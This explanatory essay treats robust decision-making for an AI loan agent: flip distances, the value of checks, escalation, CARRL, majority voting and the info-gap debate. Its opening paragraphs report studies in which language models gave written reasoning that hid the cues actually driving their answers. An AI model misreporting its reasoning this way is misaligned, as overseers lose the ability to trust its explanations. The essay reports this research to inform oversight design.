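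Researchers have found clear cases of models giving misleading reasons for their answers. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which superficial cues in the prompt led models to an answer that their written reasoning then justified on other grounds. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with no planted cues. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justified each answer differently. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better but were still not entirely faithful. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness also depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on exam questions may not carry over to loan decisions.

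Other studies find that the explanations are still useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations helped a second model predict how the first would answer a related question, and this was true for every model tested. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people too, although how much depended on how the researchers constructed the related questions.

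These findings are compatible because an explanation can predict most decisions and still omit an important influence. If the loan agent's decision depends on the postcode in 3% of cases, an explanation that mentions only income and credit score could predict the other 97%. The lender has to change the postcode and rerun the agent to find the remaining 3%.

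## Deciding whether a choice is robust enough to act on

Rerunning the agent with a different postcode or credit score shows what its choice depends on, but the lender still has to decide whether to let the agent go ahead. To decide, the lender first compares the smallest change that would flip the choice with the size of the error it could plausibly have made. It then compares how bad a wrong action would be with how bad it would be to wait for more information or for a person.

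For the loan at p = 0.78, the smallest change that would flip the choice is a fall of 0.03 in p. If p is estimated from 100 past cases, it could plausibly be off by 0.08, so the lender can't be confident that acting is better. With 10,000 past cases, the plausible error from chance alone is only about 0.008, which is too small to change the choice.

The loss from a wrong action can also be larger than the calculated gap of 0.12. If p is really 0.70, acting is 0.20 worse than escalating, and if R is also 6 instead of 4, it is 0.80 worse.

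Waiting can be unsafe. The Tempe car delayed braking for one second, when braking sooner could have reduced the speed at which it hit the woman.

### Four cases

| Flips | A wrong action is | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to cause | Cheap | R = 4, p = 0.95 ± 0.05 | Act |
| Hard to cause | Costly | R = 100, p = 0.998 ± 0.002 | Act, after checking the assumptions that the test left fixed |
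| Easy to cause | Cheap | R = 4, p = 0.76 ± 0.02 | Take either action, by a fixed convention |
| Easy to cause | Costly | R from 3 to 6, p = 0.78 ± 0.08 | Get information, escalate or find a reversible action |

The loan with R = 100 has a threshold of 0.99, and the estimate is four times the plausible error away from it. But that error covers only the assumptions the lender thought to vary. If a new kind of fraud raises the share of wrong approvals from 0.2% to 3%, the expected cost of acting rises from 0.2 to 3.

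At p = 0.76 ± 0.02, acting loses at most 0.04 and escalating at most 0.12. The flat-maximum argument applies again, so the lender shouldn't pay much for a better estimate of p. Under a fixed convention, identical applicants at least get the same decision. The lender should also check how many loan decisions would change together, because 10,000 changes on one day can overwhelm the reviewers even if each one loses little.

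### What information is worth

The value of information is how much the expected loss falls if the agent learns something before it decides. Suppose the agent could find out for certain whether its prediction is right. It would then act on a right prediction, with a loss of 0, and escalate a wrong one, with a loss of 1, so its expected loss would be 1 − p.

Without the information, an agent above the threshold acts at an expected cost of 4(1 − p), so the information is worth

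4(1 − p) − (1 − p) = 3(1 − p).

An agent below the threshold escalates at a cost of 1, so the information is worth 1 − (1 − p) = p.

| p | Choice without the information | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Escalate | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | Either | 0.75 |
| 0.78 | Act | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | Act | 0.15 |

The advice not to spend much on a close call applies to refining the estimate of p. Finding out more about the applicant, by contrast, is most valuable at the threshold. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.74 or 0.78. Learning which it is would save 0.04 half the time, or 0.02 on average, whereas learning whether this particular prediction is right would save 0.72.

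Information about an assumption can inform more than one decision. If R is equally likely to be 3 or 6, the agent acts on the average of 4.5, at an expected cost of 0.99. If it knew R, it would act at a cost of 0.66 when R is 3 and escalate at a cost of 1 when R is 6, for an average of 0.83. Knowing R would save the lender an average of only 0.16 on this loan, but it would save the same amount on every similar loan.

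### When to check before deciding

Real checks cost something and can be wrong. Suppose the agent can verify an applicant's income for 0.40, and the result is right 90% of the time, whether or not the prediction is. The agent acts if the check supports its prediction and escalates otherwise. The expected cost is

0.40 + p × 0.1 × 1 + (1 − p) × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) = 1.7 − 1.2p.

Checking has a lower expected cost than escalating when p is above 0.58, and a lower expected cost than acting immediately when p is below 0.82. At p = 0.78, the expected cost is 0.76 for checking and 0.88 for acting immediately. If the cost of the check itself rose from 0.40 to more than 0.60, checking would never be worthwhile, because its expected cost would be above 1 even at p = 0.75, where it helps most.

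Doctors have used this kind of rule for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the testing threshold, treats without testing above the test-treatment threshold, and orders the test and acts on the result when the probability is between the two. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and the treatment's benefits and risks. A safer or more accurate test widens the range in which testing makes sense.

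A test can change the probability a lot and still be useless for the decision. A text from the National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test that puts the probability of disease at 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. If the treatment threshold is below 0.76, the doctor would treat the patient either way. The income check clearly can change the decision, because it moves p from 0.78 to either 0.97 or 0.28.

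### Escalating or making the action reversible

A lender can also lower the cost of being wrong. Suppose it can approve a loan provisionally and hold the money back for a week. This costs 0.30 in administration, but it cuts the average loss on a wrong approval from 4 to 1.5 because the lender discovers most mistakes before releasing the money.

| Response at p = 0.78 | Expected cost | What would spoil it |
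|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.88 | R above 4.55 or p below 0.75 |
| Escalate | 1.00 | A slow or unreliable reviewer |
| Check the income, then decide | 0.76 | A check that is often wrong |
| Approve provisionally | 0.63 | Mistakes that nobody notices within the week |

Provisional approval has the lowest expected cost here, but only if someone looks for mistakes. If nobody does, it costs 0.30 + 0.88 = 1.18, more than any alternative. Escalating has the highest expected cost of the four, but that cost doesn't depend on p or R as long as the reviewer is always right, so escalating is the natural choice when the lender trusts neither number.

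### Taking the action with the best guaranteed score

An agent can also allow for error by comparing worst cases. It works out the largest loss each action could have within the plausible range, then takes the action whose largest loss is smallest. With p between 0.74 and 0.82, the loss from acting could be as high as 1.04 and the loss from escalating is 1, so the agent escalates.

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this rule into agents that had already finished training. They point out that certificates for ordinary classifiers flag a fragile decision without giving an alternative, while an agent has to do something at every step. Their method, CARRL, works as follows:

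1. Set the largest plausible error for each number in the observation. (Each can have its own limit, so a lender could allow 20 points for a credit score and 500 dollars for an income.)
2. Use convex relaxation to compute a guaranteed lowest Q-value for each action over all the observations within those limits.
3. Take the action with the highest guaranteed value.
4. Subtract that value from the highest Q-value that any action could have within the limits. The agent can't lose more than this difference by not knowing the true observation.

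In the loan example, acting could cost as little as 0.72 and escalating costs 1, so the agent that escalates loses at most 0.28.

Everett and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where an agent scores a point for each step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200. An ordinary DQN agent scored 200 with accurate observations and 105 when an adversary shifted each observed number by up to 0.075. CARRL, set to allow for errors of 0.1, scored 200 under the same attack.

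Too large an allowance lowered the score steeply, with or without an attack. In a simulation where an agent had to avoid a pedestrian, small allowances reduced collisions and raised the average reward when observations were wrong, but the reward dropped sharply once the allowance passed about 0.2. At 2.0, the agent moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, even though its observations were accurate. Everett and colleagues partly blame the training data because very cautious actions can take the agent into situations its network never learned to evaluate.

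The best allowance on CartPole and Pong was close to the true size of the attack, so the designer still needs a good estimate of the plausible error. Tighter bounds mattered less. In the pedestrian task, a slower, more exact calculation chose the same action more than 99% of the time when the allowance was below 0.1.

Caution adds to the cost of loan decisions too. An agent that allows for an error of m in p acts only when p is above 0.75 + m. If p is accurate and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, this margin adds 4m² to the average cost per loan. A margin of 0.04 adds less than 0.01, and one of 0.15 adds 0.09. At 0.25, the agent escalates every loan, which adds 0.25.

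The guarantee also depends on the Q-values being correct. If R is really 20, an agent with p = 0.85 ± 0.04 calculates a worst-case expected cost of 0.76 for acting and goes ahead, although the true expected cost is 3.

### Why a majority vote isn't enough

If an agent's action varies between runs, the lender can run it several times and take the most common action. If each run independently picks the right action 80% of the time, the majority of three runs is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 99%.

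The vote works because random errors differ between runs, but it doesn't correct an error that every run shares. Suppose R is really 20. The agent should then escalate the loan at 0.78, but it acts in 80% of runs because it assumes R = 4. A single run escalates 20% of the time, while the majority of eleven escalates about 1% of the time, so voting makes the right action less likely.

Voting also takes many runs when a choice is close. If the agent prefers one action in 52% of runs, a majority vote over eleven runs picks that action about 55% of the time, and a lender would need about 1,700 runs to reach 95%. The lender may do better to use the split as a signal and treat a loan on which eleven runs divide six to five as a good candidate for a check or human review. If all eleven runs agree, that shows only that random variation isn't the problem.

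### The dispute over robustness as a decision rule

When nobody can say how large the error might be, some analysts use the distance to a flip on its own, rather than comparing it with a plausible error as the lender has done so far. The best-known version is info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), he describes it as a way to find how wrong a model can be while the outcome is still guaranteed to be acceptable.

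The analyst starts with an estimate û of an unknown quantity u and sets a lowest acceptable result r*. The robustness of a decision d is the largest α for which

r(d, u) ≥ r* for every u within distance α of û,

where r(d, u) is the result of the decision if the true value is u. The analyst then prefers the decision with the largest α.

The choice depends on what the decision-maker needs. Suppose the lender expects acting to cost 0.88 and escalating to cost 1, but is four times as unsure about the cost of acting. For an error of size α, acting could cost up to 0.88 + 0.20α and escalating up to 1 + 0.05α.

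| Highest acceptable cost | Robustness of acting | Robustness of escalating | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.35 | None | Act |
| 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Act |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.00 | Escalate |

A lender that must keep its costs low has to act, even though the cost of acting is less certain. One that can accept a cost of 1.10 should escalate, because the cost of escalating is more predictable, though its expected value is higher. A lender that insists on the predicted 0.88 has no robustness, since any unfavorable error would put the cost above its limit. Ben-Haim contrasts this approach with preparing for the worst case, which requires a limit on the error. If α can't exceed 1, the worst-case cost is 1.08 for acting and 1.05 for escalating, so a worst-case rule escalates regardless of what cost the lender can accept.

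The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. In *Fooled by Local Robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) argues that its measure of robustness is the radius of stability, an older measure that describes only the neighbourhood of the estimate. This is a serious problem if the estimate is poor and the range of possible values is vast, the conditions the theory is meant for. He also argues, in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, that the method is a simple case of the maximin rule Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s.

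A numerical example in Sniedovich's undated *A Short Second Opinion on Info-Gap Decision Theory* shows the problem. The estimate is 0, and the true value could be any number. The first option fails only if the true value is between 1.23 and 2.78 or between −2.78 and −1.23. The second fails whenever the true value is more than 1.429 from 0. Info-gap ranks the second option higher because its nearest failure is further from 0. (The web page gives this distance as 1.08 for the first option, although its intervals imply 1.23. Both are below 1.429, so the ranking is the same.) Over the range from −10 to 10, the first option succeeds for 84.5% of values and the second for 14.3%.

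Ben-Haim replied in the same issue of the journal. He writes that info-gap starts from the analyst's model but isn't local for that reason. The analyst can be confident in a decision only near the model if its radius is small, but over a wide range if its radius is large. He also argues that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities, and cites evidence from foraging animals and financial markets. He was an author of all the studies he cites as evidence, and he accepts that the link doesn't always hold. It fails in Sniedovich's example if the true value is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10.

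The argument continued in ecology, where conservation planners had taken up the method. Mark Burgman and Helen Regan defended it in a letter, and Sniedovich (2014) replied in *Response to burgman and regan* that older models had filled any such gap decades earlier. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) take a more moderate position in their review, *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, advising ecologists to weigh the method's strengths and weaknesses and not to use it by default. Their concerns include its dependence on the first estimate, its local analysis, and the arbitrary way analysts scale the errors. They also find that ecologists use it almost entirely for uncertain parameters and typically ignore errors in the model's structure, which can be just as severe.

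Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a large radius. Ben-Haim leaves this to the analyst's judgement, but an analyst who can judge it must already have some idea of the plausible error. Hayes and colleagues are also concerned about the ad hoc use of plausibility. The objection is therefore strongest when the estimate is little more than a guess. A lender with 100 past cases can put a limit on the error in p and compare the radius with it, but one that guessed R = 4 can't tell from the break-even value of 4.55 whether the guess is good.

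If the estimate is poor, the lender should also test values far from it and calculate what share of them support the choice. *Robustness Metrics* notes that different measures of robustness can rank the same options differently, as the radius and the share of successful values do in Sniedovich's example.

### Buffer zones have edges too

A designer might try to prevent flips by adding a buffer zone around the threshold. If the agent escalates everything in the zone, this only moves the threshold. With a zone from 0.70 to 0.80, the agent acts above 0.80 and escalates below it, so a loan at 0.799 still gets a different result from one at 0.801. (Hysteresis avoids this by keeping the previous action, but a new application has no previous action.)

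The zone matters if the agent does something else inside it, such as checking the applicant's income. With the costs above, the zone runs from 0.58 to 0.82, so an error in p now has to exceed 0.24 to move a loan across it from acting to escalating.

Smaller flips, between checking and one of the other actions, become more common because there are two edges instead of one. If p is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, 8% of loans fall within 0.02 of a single threshold, and 16% fall within 0.02 of one of the two edges. If the assumed costs are right, these flips lose almost nothing, because the two neighbouring actions cost nearly the same at each edge.

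A zone can also cost less than a single threshold if the assumptions are wrong. If R is really 20, acting at the single threshold of 0.75 costs 5 and escalating costs 1, a difference of 4. At the zone's upper edge of 0.82, acting costs 3.60 and checking costs 1.00, a difference of 2.60. That is still a lot to lose on a loan just above the zone, so R needs to be checked even when a zone is used.

With the same even spread, 48% of loans would fall in the zone and need a check, and the cost of 0.40 may not hold at that volume.

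### A checklist for the loan at 0.78

Suppose the lender can't approve the loan provisionally, but it can check the applicant's income. The agent's p comes from 100 past cases, and records of past losses put R between 3 and 6.

1. **Find the nearest flips.** The choice changes if p falls to 0.75, if R rises to 4.55, or if p is 0.765 and R is 4.3.
2. **Compare them with the plausible errors.** The interval for p runs from 0.70 to 0.86, and R could be as high as 6. Both ranges include a flip. Rerunning the agent and taking a vote would not narrow either of them.
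3. **Check the limits.** If the lender forbids automatic decisions with more than a 20% chance of error, the agent can't act immediately. After a favourable income check the chance of error is about 3%, so it can.
4. **Work out the cost of each response across the range.** The table gives the expected costs at the estimate and at the two extremes, along with the largest regret anywhere in the range.

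| Response | p = 0.78, R = 4 | p = 0.70, R = 6 | p = 0.86, R = 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.88 | 1.80 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Escalate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Check, then decide | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

5. **Choose.** Checking is the cheapest response at the estimate and never loses more than 0.23, so the agent should check the income first. Ordinary code should then compare the result with the threshold, because language models often don't follow a stated threshold reliably.
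6. **Test an assumption well outside the range.** If R is really 20, checking costs 1.12, which is 0.12 more than escalating. Acting immediately would cost 3.40 more.
7. **Test the new assumption.** The plan now depends on the income check, which has to be right at least 82% of the time to be better than acting immediately at p = 0.78 and R = 4. If it was right in 90 of 100 past cases, the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%, so the lender can go ahead with the check.
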